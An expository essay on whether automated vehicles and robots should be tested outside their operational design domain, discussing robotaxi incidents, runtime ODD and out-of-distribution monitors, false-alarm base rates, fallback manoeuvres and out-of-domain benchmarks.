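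A large fireworks display on 4 July 2026 caused severe congestion in San Francisco, and some people blamed Waymo's cars. Validas, a company that sells help with safety cases, presents the evening as an example of how hard it is to recognise the edge of an abstract ODD, but doesn't establish what the cars did or whether they had left their ODD. The incident therefore adds little evidence about how often deployed systems meet conditions outside their ODD, though it shows that the fireworks in the earlier example were plausible.

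### When people take a system outside its domain

Besides bad weather and blocked drains, a driver's choice of where to use a system can take it outside its ODD. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes in Florida, at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019. In both, a Tesla using Autopilot struck a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access roads, where such crossings don't occur, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

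After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions for which they had designed them. After the Delray Beach crash, it listed Tesla's failure to do so among the contributing factors. Tesla had replied that ODD limits didn't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. This argument has some merit, since Autopilot is not an ADS and the driver has to watch the road throughout. But it means that q depends on where the customer chooses to drive. If a customer's daily commute runs along a highway with crossings, the route itself may take the car outside its intended conditions every morning.

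On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The crash shows a different kind of gap, since the NTSB found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB also found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, whose job was to intervene, was looking at a phone.

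Uber was deliberately testing on that road and at that hour, so an ODD that specified only roads, light and weather would have included the trip. Whether it also included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk depends on how one interprets the absence of such pedestrians from the list. Treating that omission as a reason not to test the case would be unreasonable. People cross roads away from crosswalks in every city, and a test plan drawn from the target operational domain would have included such a crossing among its first cases.

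### What the public data can't show

A proper estimate of q would need the distance vehicles drive in each condition and a record of every exit. No public source provides both.

California has long required companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. The reports include mileage, but they are a poor measure of how often vehicles meet conditions outside their domain. A driver may take over in ordinary conditions because the car brakes too hard, and the reports don't record a car driving through an excluded condition if nobody intervenes. Companies describe the causes in their own words and don't divide the mileage by weather or road condition. The reports also cover testing, not the driverless passenger service in which most of the incidents above took place.

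Federal crash reports come closer to providing this information. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and the report form includes a field for whether the vehicle was within its ODD. However, companies may claim the answer as confidential business information, in which case the public files show a redaction. Even a complete set of answers would cover only crashes, so it might omit the closed-lane entries of October and November, which involved no collisions.

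Public ODDs are also incomplete. California's DMV publishes a description for each company with a permit, but those descriptions don't show what was allowed in San Antonio or Phoenix. When the Public Utilities Commission asked whether it should extend public disclosure to pilot services and later ODD changes, Waymo said there was no need because the DMV already published descriptions. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep plans to expand their service areas private for a while, but researchers can learn little from an incident report without the ODD in force that day.

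Information about stoppages is also incomplete. Waymo at first treated the number of stops in the power cut as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, the company's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the total but maintained its general claim to confidentiality. The city still can't see where the stops happened or how long each one lasted.

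Suppose a company did publish every bad event. The count would still mix up the two quantities that matter. If vehicles make N trips, the expected number of failures in excluded conditions is

N × q × p_E,

and a count gives an estimate of the whole product. Take the 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn, treating a closed lane as an excluded condition for the sake of the example. Perhaps the cars met only 11 closures that could have confused them and entered every one. Perhaps they met 11,000 and entered one in a thousand. In the first case, a single staged closure of the right kind would reveal the fault. In the second, a tester would need about 3,000 staged closures to have a 95% chance of seeing even one entry. Only Waymo could say which is nearer the truth, and only if it records the closures that its cars handled well.

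Failures of this kind were not rare for the fleet. It had eleven known cases in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, an average of one every three or four days, and the true rate was higher if some went unnoticed. The risk to a single passenger may still have been tiny, so a regulator and a passenger could reasonably disagree about whether the record is alarming.

### The overall crash record

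The best evidence on the other side is Waymo's overall safety record. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers) and that its technology drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries (Claims Journal).

Waymo's figure is directly relevant because a serious crash matters whether or not the car was inside its ODD. If the figure is right and covers all of Waymo's driving, the company's serious-crash rate across all conditions is 5% of human drivers' rate, and crashes outside the ODD can't contribute more than that. In that case, exits from the ODD can't have been common and also often caused injuries. The case for testing beyond the ODD therefore probably can't rest on the claim that robotaxis are *currently* injuring large numbers of people there.

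It is much less informative about a rare condition. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 lies outside the ODD, and that the cars have serious crashes on those miles at ten times the human rate. This adds only 0.001h to the total, or a tenth of a percentage point in the comparison with human drivers. The crash rate on those miles would also be hard to measure directly. A record of 100 million miles would include only 10,000 of them. If human drivers have one serious crash per million miles, again an invented figure, the expected number of crashes on those 10,000 miles is 0.01 at the human rate and 0.1 at ten times that rate, so it would be unsurprising to see none in either case.

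Waymo can also keep its cars off the road when conditions look bad, as it did on flood-prone roads after April, whereas people often have to drive home anyway. This makes the service safer, but it also means that the low crash rate partly reflects how well Waymo keeps its cars inside their operational design domain. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how a car behaves outside that domain.

Finally, the comparison counts only crashes, so it leaves out an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late, even if the delay harms the patient. It also leaves out the 11 entries into closed lanes because none led to a collision, although people may be working in a closed lane.

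## Whether a system can notice it has left its domain and respond safely

Public records can't show how a vehicle behaves outside its ODD. This matters less if the vehicle reliably notices that it has left and responds safely, and anyone who would stop testing at the ODD's boundary is relying on the vehicle to do both. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides this claim into parts for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The truck must correctly classify the conditions around it, determine from them that it has left its ODD, and carry out a manoeuvre that limits the risk.

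The earlier figure r, the share of trips in excluded conditions on which the shuttle notices in time and stops safely, is therefore a product:

r = P(correct measurement) × P(recognition, given correct measurement) × P(safe response, given recognition).

If each of these probabilities is 95%, r is about 86%. If 500 trips in 100,000 meet an excluded condition, the system fails at some step in about 71 of them.

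### How a system checks its domain while running

The simplest check compares a measurement with a limit. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe such a check for a self-parking car. While the car is running, a monitor reads rain in centimetres per hour, fog as visibility in metres and light in lux. Any single value outside its permitted range counts as an ODD exit.

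*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an ODD monitor flown on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A learned component looks for people on the landing site, and the drone breaks off the landing if it finds any. The monitor checks that the drone is between 20 and 50 metres up, flying at no more than 10 metres per second, with its camera tilted by no more than 10 degrees, and inside a mapped boundary. The engineers based these limits on the available training data and their own judgement. The drone itself may fly at up to 100 metres, so at 60 metres the flight is normal and only the person detector is outside its ODD. A sensible response would be to ignore the detector until the drone has descended.

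Maps and weather feeds can give earlier warning. The *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), from the NDS Association, an industry group for map data, describes giving a vehicle information about the road along its intended path so that it can stay within its ODD. The shuttle could stay in its depot when a storm is forecast, but no map or forecast shows that leaves have just blocked a particular drain.

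The shuttle has to detect the water with its own sensors, and it may have little time. In *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection*, Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026) use cameras to recognise roadworks at the end of a straight road and roadworks that appear suddenly after a turn. Their method averages its signals over time so that one misread image doesn't trigger an alarm. They report that it can detect exits in advance, but they evaluated it only qualitatively, so they give no miss rate.

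Averaging also delays the alarm, so the shuttle travels further before it brakes. Suppose each image scores 0 for a clear road and 1 for water, the newest image counts for a fifth of the running average, and the alarm sounds above 0.5. The shuttle then needs four images of water in a row to trigger the alarm. At ten images a second and 25 km/h, it travels almost three metres in that time, and then needs about eight more to brake gently. The extra distance hardly matters on a straight road, but it could affect whether the shuttle stops short of the water at the bend.

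Engineers have also tried general models that accept both images and text. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) tested four of them as "ODD sensors" without training them for the task. With this approach, engineers can rewrite the instructions when the ODD changes instead of retraining a model. Results were best when the instructions defined each condition, asked for step-by-step reasoning and divided the work among several assigned roles. Some other ways of prompting reduced recall, meaning that the models missed more of the conditions that were present. A shuttle relying on such a model would not stop for standing water that the model missed.

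### One detector and its errors

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data, so it doesn't need a list of conditions. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022) built one into SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object on a collision course, a learned component decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and the detector can then reject that decision.

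The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If an image consists of n numbers xᵢ and the rebuilt image of numbers x′ᵢ, the score is the average squared difference:

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

SMIRK treats the image as unfamiliar if e is above 0.004. The detector's false-alarm rate is the share of inputs it should accept but rejects, and its miss rate is the share of inputs it should reject but accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. SMIRK's developers had to switch the detector off for objects closer than ten metres, where its scores were unreliable.

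They trained the pedestrian component on three simulated adults and a few images of cylinders. The final test used a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training. The results for objects within 80 metres, from 158,066 images, were:

| | False detections | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian component alone | 330 | 210 |
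| With the out-of-distribution detector | 23 | 2,972 |

The detector rejected every cube and pyramid. Without it, SMIRK would have failed its requirement of at most one false detection per thousand images. But the number of missed pedestrians rose fourteenfold, and in the published counts the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The pedestrian component had found him, but the detector then discarded the result. SMIRK still met its requirement for missed pedestrians, which allowed up to 7% within 50 metres.

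In SMIRK, rejecting an image means *not* braking, so a false alarm from the detector could kill someone. In the shuttle, where an alarm would mean stopping, the same error might cause only a minute's delay. SMIRK did better in simulation than expected from the image counts. It braked in all 25 simulated approaches to a pedestrian, four of them to the construction worker, and hit only two of the pedestrians, both of whom had started within 20 metres of the car. But the simulator varied little apart from moving clouds, so the perfect record on cubes and pyramids is weak evidence of how SMIRK would handle a mattress or a fallen branch.

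Borg and colleagues also had to decide which part of the image to score. Scoring the whole image looked promising for nightfall and heavy fog, but a strange object changed so little of the image that it barely affected the score. They switched to scoring the area around each detected object. A shuttle may need both methods, since floodwater can fill the view while a missing manhole cover takes up very little of it.

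### Unfamiliar input without an exit, and an exit without unfamiliar input

The construction worker was an out-of-distribution input, but SMIRK was still within its ODD because he was a pedestrian on a country road in daylight. A system can also leave its ODD while its inputs look familiar. If the shuttle turns into an unmapped street with the same houses and kerbs as the mapped one beside it, it leaves its ODD, but its camera component has nothing unusual to detect.

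The runway study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also found out-of-domain images in its data. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset satisfied the ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. The researchers removed the rest. If they had kept them, their model would have learned to treat thousands of out-of-domain views as ordinary.

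A system can leave its domain or meet unfamiliar data without making an error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it discards. They found that very good scores at detecting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety and don't show which monitor is best at catching errors.

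This is good advice for protecting one component, but replacing ODD monitoring with it would be a mistake, because a shuttle can correctly identify everything in front of it and still be in conditions its brakes or tyres can't handle.

### A test of three monitors on runway images

The same runway study includes the most informative recent test of ODD monitoring. The researchers trained a small object detector to find the runway in simulated images of a landing, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways it had not met before. They then added three monitors:

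- An ODD monitor checks the aircraft's distance, approach angles and attitude against fixed limits.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, against the training data.
- A third monitor compares values inside the model with those from training images on which the model was right.

| Monitors in use (share of all images) | Model errors caught | Model errors missed | Correct results rejected |
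|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD only | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution only | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors catch nearly half of the errors, but they reject 41% of the images, and the model is still wrong on about 18% of the images they accept, compared with 20% without monitoring. The researchers conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical systems. Their monitors were deliberately simple, so more sophisticated ones may well do better.

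In most of the rejections counted as "wrong," the ODD monitor correctly detected that the aircraft was outside the stated limits. The model often worked there anyway, so these rejections reflect where the limits were set more than the monitor's ability to detect them.

Fog exposed a more serious weakness. The written ODD requires clear daylight, but the dataset doesn't record the weather, so the ODD monitor could check only position and attitude. It could not detect the artificial fog that the researchers added to the images, which left detection to the out-of-distribution monitor. That monitor rejected 40% of images in light fog, 79% in medium fog and 95% in heavy fog, but it had also rejected 19% of the original images. A test that used only heavy fog would have missed that the monitor accepted 60% of images in light fog.

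The shuttle has the same problem with the condition "no standing water". It can measure its speed directly with a speedometer, but it has no gauge for the depth of water twenty metres ahead. If the ODD monitor relies on the same camera component that misses brown water, it will report that the road is dry.

### Why most alarms are false when exits are rare

In the runway test, a fifth of the images caused errors. ODD exits on a road are likely to be much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. With q again the share of trips that meet an excluded condition, let h be the share of those trips on which the detector raises an alarm, and f its false-alarm rate on ordinary trips. The probability that an alarm is real is then

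P(exit | alarm) = qh / (qh + (1 − q)f).

Take a detector that catches 99% of exits and raises a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary trips. Over 100,000 trips, it would produce:

| Trips with an exit | Exits caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 495 | 995 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Most of its alarms are false because there are so many ordinary trips on which it can make a mistake. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, and reports that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred.

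A false-alarm rate of 1% *per trip* is also hard to achieve. A five-minute trip at ten images a second produces 3,000 images, so if errors on separate images were independent, the rate per image would have to be about one in 300,000. Successive images resemble each other, so the true requirement is looser, but a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of images would still cause far too many false alarms if a single rejection stops the shuttle.

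Test results can easily hide how many of a monitor's flags would be false in real use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined monitors for AI agents on a set of runs, 87% of which had failed. Between 97% and 99% of the monitors' flags were correct, but the paper points out that most would be false at realistic failure rates.

One reasonable reply is for the maker to require a second, different sign before stopping, such as an alarm from the monitor for drag on the wheels. If the two detectors made independent errors at the rates above, and one trip in a thousand involved an exit, requiring both alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9% to about 91%, but the system would miss two exits in a hundred instead of one. However, a heavy storm can cause errors in both detectors at once, and the drag alarm comes too late to keep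 the shuttle dry.

The other reply is that false alarms may be worth accepting. If 9% of alarms are real, there are about ten false ones for every real one, so stopping makes sense if driving on after leaving the domain is more than ten times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. On a quiet street it probably is. The shuttle can also slow down at the first sign and stop only if the evidence grows, which further reduces the harm from a mistake. These are good answers, but they depend on false alarms remaining as rare as the maker thinks.

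False alarms may become more common when conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail at its task. In one set of simulated tasks, it gave early warning of 48% of failures, compared with 39% for a version that stopped learning after deployment. Its false-alarm rate was normally 8% to 9%, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of change occurred together. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran statistical detectors continuously and found that correcting for repeated checks reduced false alarms but also made the detectors less sensitive. A developer who reduces a monitor's false alarms may therefore be raising its miss rate without measuring it.

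### When stopping is the dangerous choice

If the shuttle does notice that it has left its domain, the fallback described in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) either keeps the vehicle going in a reduced mode, for example more slowly, or starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. That manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, usually a stop.

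Some designs have a person take over instead. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, warn that people often get too little time to react, and that long periods of monitoring make them inattentive. The shuttle has no driver, so a fallback that relied on one would leave the passengers to handle the situation.

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the shuttle stops. If it stops before the water, it has responded safely. If it stops in the water while the level is rising, its passengers are in more danger every minute, and reversing may be better if the motor and rear sensors still work. Smoke is harder, because the shuttle may be unable to detect which way leads out. A driver approaching from behind at 50 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop, even with firm braking, and can't stop in time if the smoke hides the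 shuttle until it is 15 metres away. In a live freeway lane, a stopped vehicle is an obstacle to fast traffic, and its passengers can't safely get out.

Stopped robotaxis had obstructed other people before the San Francisco power cut. Thieme and colleagues report that in June 2022 more than half a dozen robotaxis blocked a San Francisco street for a couple of hours, and that in September another stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. They treat both as failures inside the ODD and suggest that driving to a parking space before stopping might have been less disruptive. Even a maker who accepts only in-domain testing should therefore test where its vehicles stop.

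A change of conditions can also make a vehicle unsafe before any fallback has begun. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car following another at a safe distance when rain starts. The road becomes slippery, and the same distance is suddenly too short.

Suppose the faster shuttle is doing 50 km/h behind a van and reacts in one second. If the shuttle can brake at 6 metres per second squared in the dry and the van at 7, the shuttle needs a gap of about 16 metres. If rain cuts those figures to 3 and 5, it needs about 27 metres. Driving 5 km/h slower than the van, the shuttle takes roughly eight seconds to fall back the extra 11 metres, and until then an emergency stop by the van could cause a collision. Fraunhofer proposes two thresholds to decide whether the vehicle may carry on, one for its remaining braking capacity and one for the time it needs to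 become safe again. If it may not, it should begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. Rain that is still within the ODD's limit can also make the gap too short, so a test that begins only at that limit may start too late.

### The competence of the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues, in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should ask how well the whole robot copes when one learned component meets unfamiliar input. Much machine-learning research measures how far a model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar data, but that drop may not affect the robot at all, while a single mistake can cause a crash. In their example, a delivery drone's failure to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away probably doesn't matter, but failure to detect a nearby tree does.

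A robot must also choose an action even when its monitor reports that a component is unreliable. A drone, for example, can't return "don't know" and hover indefinitely. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together. If the drone's object detector becomes unreliable, the drone might land, but it must use its limited remaining sensing to avoid landing on a busy road.

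Training usually shuffles images from many days and kinds of weather, but a real trip often has only one kind, so a vision system that handles that weather poorly may make errors in image after image. One missed pedestrian in an otherwise good sequence may be harmless, so Sinha and colleagues ask how many misses in a row the robot can tolerate. They add that a robot can sometimes avoid unfamiliar situations, for instance by not flying aggressively in conditions for which it has little data.

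SMIRK supports their view. Its component often drew a poorly fitting box around a distant child, which the image test counted as a false detection even though braking for that child would have been right. In these cases, the image score did not reflect the danger to people.

Judging the system as a whole supports the maker's case as well as the passenger's. The shuttle doesn't need a camera that recognizes floods if other sensors stop it in time. But showing that they do requires testing the components together, because neither the camera's test results nor a perfect score for the brakes on a dry track can establish it.

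### A ship that changes its plan

A system that leaves its ODD could also adapt instead of stopping at once. In April 2026, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues tried this in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, using a simplified simulated ship among two types of crewed vessels. They describe the ship's surroundings by how many vessels of each type are near (none, few or many) and whether the time to a collision is short or long. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible situations. They take the probability of moving from each situation to another, or to a failure, from test data.

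While the ship sails, a program updates these probabilities and calculates the chance of failure over the next 50 situations. If that chance exceeds a set limit, the program excludes the most dangerous situation, meaning the ship must not continue through it, and recalculates. It may exclude up to four situations. In the simulation, excluding a situation corresponds to a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

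The researchers represented conditions outside the ODD, such as a vessel moving faster than expected, by randomly perturbing the probabilities. The program found a plan that met both safety limits in 14 of 20 variants, while the fixed controller met them in none.

The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported variants are ones in which a violation had already occurred, so the fixed controller's score of zero follows almost directly from how the variants were selected. The limits were also so loose that a system could avoid a violation and still be far from safe. A plan could pass with a 94% chance of a near collision within the next 50 situations, because the limit was 95%.

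More importantly for the shuttle, the ship has to detect the other vessels, tell the two types apart and estimate their distance before it can adapt. Its list of situations doesn't include a floating container. The method helps when a familiar kind of danger becomes more frequent, but it doesn't help the ship recognise a new kind.

### Out-of-domain tests that in-domain testing still needs

A maker can accept all of this and still reasonably hold that the shuttle does not have to provide service in a flood. But the maker still has to run some tests in conditions the ODD excludes, because nobody can estimate r without them.

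The maker has to measure the miss rate with the excluded condition present, both near the boundary and far beyond it. In the runway study, light fog was much harder to detect than thick fog, while a detector tuned on puddles might miss very deep water. The tests should use the shuttle's full set of sensors and include brown water, glare and water that appears suddenly after a bend. The same detector then has to run on many ordinary trips, because a shuttle that stopped for everything would also have a perfect miss rate.

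Testing also has to cover the response under the condition that caused the exit. If an engineer sends a shuttle a fake "flood" signal and it stops well on dry asphalt, the test shows only that the shuttle responds to the signal. Real smoke could block its sensors, and real water could weaken its brakes. A vehicle can also keep moving after its detector works correctly, as when the Waymo car in San Antonio recognised the water and drove on.

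Finally, some tests have to begin after the exit has failed. A maker who runs no such tests is assuming that r is 1. No detector in these experiments had a negligible miss rate across the conditions that mattered, so the shuttle will sometimes enter the water before detecting it. The maker can start the shuttle in a shallow basin with no one on board and check whether it detects the water late, stops driving deeper and would let people out. Simulation can cover depths that would wreck the vehicle.

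## What a test result outside the domain can show

Suppose the maker runs the test in the shallow basin. The shuttle rolls in, detects the water after two metres and cuts its motor, but its doors stay locked. An opponent of out-of-domain testing can object that this is neither a pass nor a failure, because nobody promised anything about water. They can also object that the result doesn't predict how the shuttle would behave in a real flood, which will be deeper or dirtier than the basin. The first objection has a fairly good answer, but the evidence on the second is mixed.

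### Four possible pass criteria

A tester can choose from at least four criteria, which suit different conditions.

| Pass criterion | What the shuttle has to do | Where it might make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Full performance | Drive as well as it does in permitted conditions | Rain just above the limit, if the maker hopes to raise the limit |
| Reduced performance | Keep working, with no more than a stated loss | Heavier rain, at half speed |
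| Recognised exit and safe fallback | Notice the condition and reach an acceptable state | Water on the road ahead |
| No broken safety rule | Avoid certain actions, whatever else happens | Water the shuttle is already in, or a hazard nobody foresaw |

Opponents are right that full performance is the wrong criterion for a flood, but their objection doesn't affect the other three criteria. For the basin, the maker might require the shuttle to detect the water within one metre and to release its doors after stopping. If the maker wrote these requirements down before the test, the shuttle clearly failed both.

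A test that allows reduced performance needs a number for the acceptable loss. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, suggests sorting inputs into levels, from those that match the training data to those "very far" from it, and setting an acceptable failure rate for each level. Certifiers would also estimate how often the system will encounter inputs at each level. These levels work well for rain, which has an obvious scale, but are less helpful for comparing different hazards, since nobody can say whether smoke is further from the shuttle's design conditions than a flood.

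Safety rules are the least demanding criterion, but they apply most widely. The rule "Never accelerate while the emergency stop is on" applies in a flood, in smoke and in conditions nobody has specified. However, a shuttle can satisfy such rules by never leaving its depot, so testers also need ordinary tests in which it has to drive.

Vehicle regulators have already made their criteria less specific to individual tests. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, observe that conventional rules set out a test under a few conditions and define a pass only for those conditions. Newer rules for automated driving set requirements across a range of operating conditions, and authorities can retest vehicles already on sale against them. These rules still centre on the ODD, but they show that regulators can define a pass by how the vehicle behaves, without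 listing every test in advance.

### Images from outside the driving task

The street-image benchmark *WildDash* has used an out-of-domain pass criterion since 2018. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) used it to test programs that label every pixel of an image as road, person, sky and so on. They took their hazards from CV-HAZOP, an earlier checklist for computer vision. Of the 156 test images, 141 show traffic scenes and 15 lie outside the task, including an upside-down street, pure sensor noise, an anthill and an aquarium.

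Zendel and colleagues accept either a legitimate label or "invalid" as correct for these 15 images. They rejected the simplest rule, which would accept only "invalid", because the boundary of the task is unclear. An upside-down street still contains a road, and a program that finds it has made no error. A program that labels part of the aquarium as road is wrong under both rules.

The test compared three versions of one program that differed only in their training images. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and correct labels, and a perfect score is 100.

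| Training images | Score on the benchmark | Score on the images outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000, from Central European cities | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| About 3,000, from around the world | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| 18,000, from around the world | 29.8 | 27.4 |

Between the last two rows, the benchmark score hardly changes, but the score outside the task more than doubles. Fifteen images are too few for a strong conclusion about these programs, but the comparison suggests that a program's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how it handles images it should decline to label.

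Later results are consistent with this. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) kept this kind of testing in the benchmark's successor and added many more out-of-domain images, such as a blank frame. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* describes a 2022 result in which an entry had the best ordinary score but came slightly behind overall because it did worse on such images. Engineers can also deliberately improve this behaviour. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019) describes programs trained on images with unrelated pictures pasted in as examples of things to reject. These programs did far better than earlier entries on images outside the task and also took the highest overall score.

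A program that marked everything invalid would get full marks on the 15 images but fail on the other 141. The benchmark also tests only labels, not how a vehicle responds to them.

### Abnormal messages and safety rules

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes the use of general safety rules to judge whole robots. Over five years, the researchers tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, factory arms, and uncrewed land, air and sea vehicles. Their tool, ASTAA, intercepts messages between a robot's software components. It replaces a value with an abnormal one, such as an enormous number or NaN ("not a number"), and lets the other messages through so that the robot keeps running. It then checks whether the software crashes or freezes, and whether the robot breaks a safety rule.

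They analysed more than 150 faults from 11 of the projects. About 69% appeared as crashes or freezes, but many of the systems had no written safety rules to check. In one system that did have them, 64% of the faults broke a rule without causing a crash or a freeze. For example, one robot's software checked whether its current speed was above a limit. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so when the speed reading was NaN, the check never flagged the robot as too fast, and it kept accelerating. A speed of NaN is outside any sensible ODD, but it would still be odd to say that the robot had neither passed nor failed the test.

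A single bad value in one field was enough to trigger 42% of the faults, and checks on incoming values could have prevented all but 14. But of the 133 faults that the team could classify by whether they depended on other messages, 74 appeared only after such messages had started the robot up or kept it running. Testing one component on its own might have missed these 74.

One case suggests that a test result outside the domain can also help predict failures in actual use. ASTAA found that a robot arm could accept an unlimited negative angle and swing into its own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later they accidentally produced it, and the arm seriously damaged an expensive tool.

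This is only one anecdote, Hutchison and colleagues didn't compare their method with others, and most of the systems were prototypes. A more basic limitation is that the tests put bad numbers in messages but don't expose the systems to physical conditions such as a flood. They cover the "invalid inputs" in the old definition of robustness much better than its "stressful environmental conditions", although the two can overlap, since water in a wheel sensor may well produce a nonsensical speed.

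### How performance falls as conditions worsen

A test outside the domain is more useful if performance declines gradually. If the shuttle detects slightly fewer pedestrians with each extra millimetre of rain an hour, a tester can take a few measurements and estimate its performance at rainfall rates in between. Such estimates are unreliable if the shuttle works at 12 millimetres an hour but detects no pedestrians at 13.

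In 2020, Lohn disputed the common criticism that AI is brittle, meaning that it works well within some limits and fails as soon as it leaves them. He degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways, such as blur, darkness and noise, at ten strengths each, and tested five image classifiers on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though the shape of the curve varied and some declines were more sudden. All five classifiers did worse with many small obstructions than with a single large one that hid about as much of the picture.

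However, a gradual average can hide sudden failures. Suppose a detector recognises five pedestrians in clear air and completely loses one more at each of five increasing fog levels. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0% in equal steps, although it loses each pedestrian all at once. The curve is useful for estimating how many pedestrians a fleet will miss, but it doesn't show that one pedestrian is already completely undetected at the first fog level.

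The declines can also be steep. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied 15 artificial corruptions to street images, each at five strengths. A standard detector kept 33% of its normal score on average. In realistic simulated fog, it kept 83%, falling to 69% when the fog's density doubled and 51% when it doubled again.

These detectors are old, and some newer driving models do more than find objects. End-to-end models plan a path directly from sensor data. On recorded drives with simulated weather, the planner in *GraphWorld* (2026) had an average collision rate of 0.16 in rain and 0.17 in snow and in fog, compared with 0.08 in clear conditions. An earlier planner, SparseDrive, had higher rates of 0.30 to 0.36 in the same bad weather, but the newer planner's collision rate still about doubled when conditions were not clear. Because the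 drives were recordings, a planner's mistakes could not affect its later sensor data.

Models that use language may be more robust. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a relative measure of collisions under corrupted sensor data rose to about 908% in extreme weather, but stayed between 100% and 200% for language-driven models. A relative measure can rise this far from a low starting point, so the 908% figure doesn't show that the cars would crash constantly. Language-driven models that reasoned in several steps did worse than the others, possibly because errors built up along the way.

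*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in real bad weather, with more than 13,000 questions about camera, lidar and radar data. Existing vision-language models consistently did worse in these conditions, although the size of the decline varied a lot between models. One part of the benchmark tests whether a model is aware of how much it can observe, which is close to the criterion of a recognised exit.

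### Whether artificial bad weather predicts the real thing

Most of these results come from altered images, because tests in real storms are hard to arrange. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that scores under artificial corruption are related to scores in real conditions. They trained detectors on ordinary images, on copies repainted in the textures of various paintings, or on both. Higher scores below mean more accurate detection.

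| Training images | Artificial corruption | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted only | 14.7 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of image gives the best result in every column, which supports their conclusion. But the artificial test ranks "repainted only" above "ordinary", and in real snow and at night that order is reversed. A buyer choosing between those two detectors from the artificial test would have picked the wrong one. (The real images come from a different collection of street scenes, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the weather.)

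Their result for rain is even less conclusive. The ordinary detector kept 99% of its clear-weather score on images labelled "rainy", but many of those images show only wet roads. Real data can also be misleading if the label covers mild conditions.

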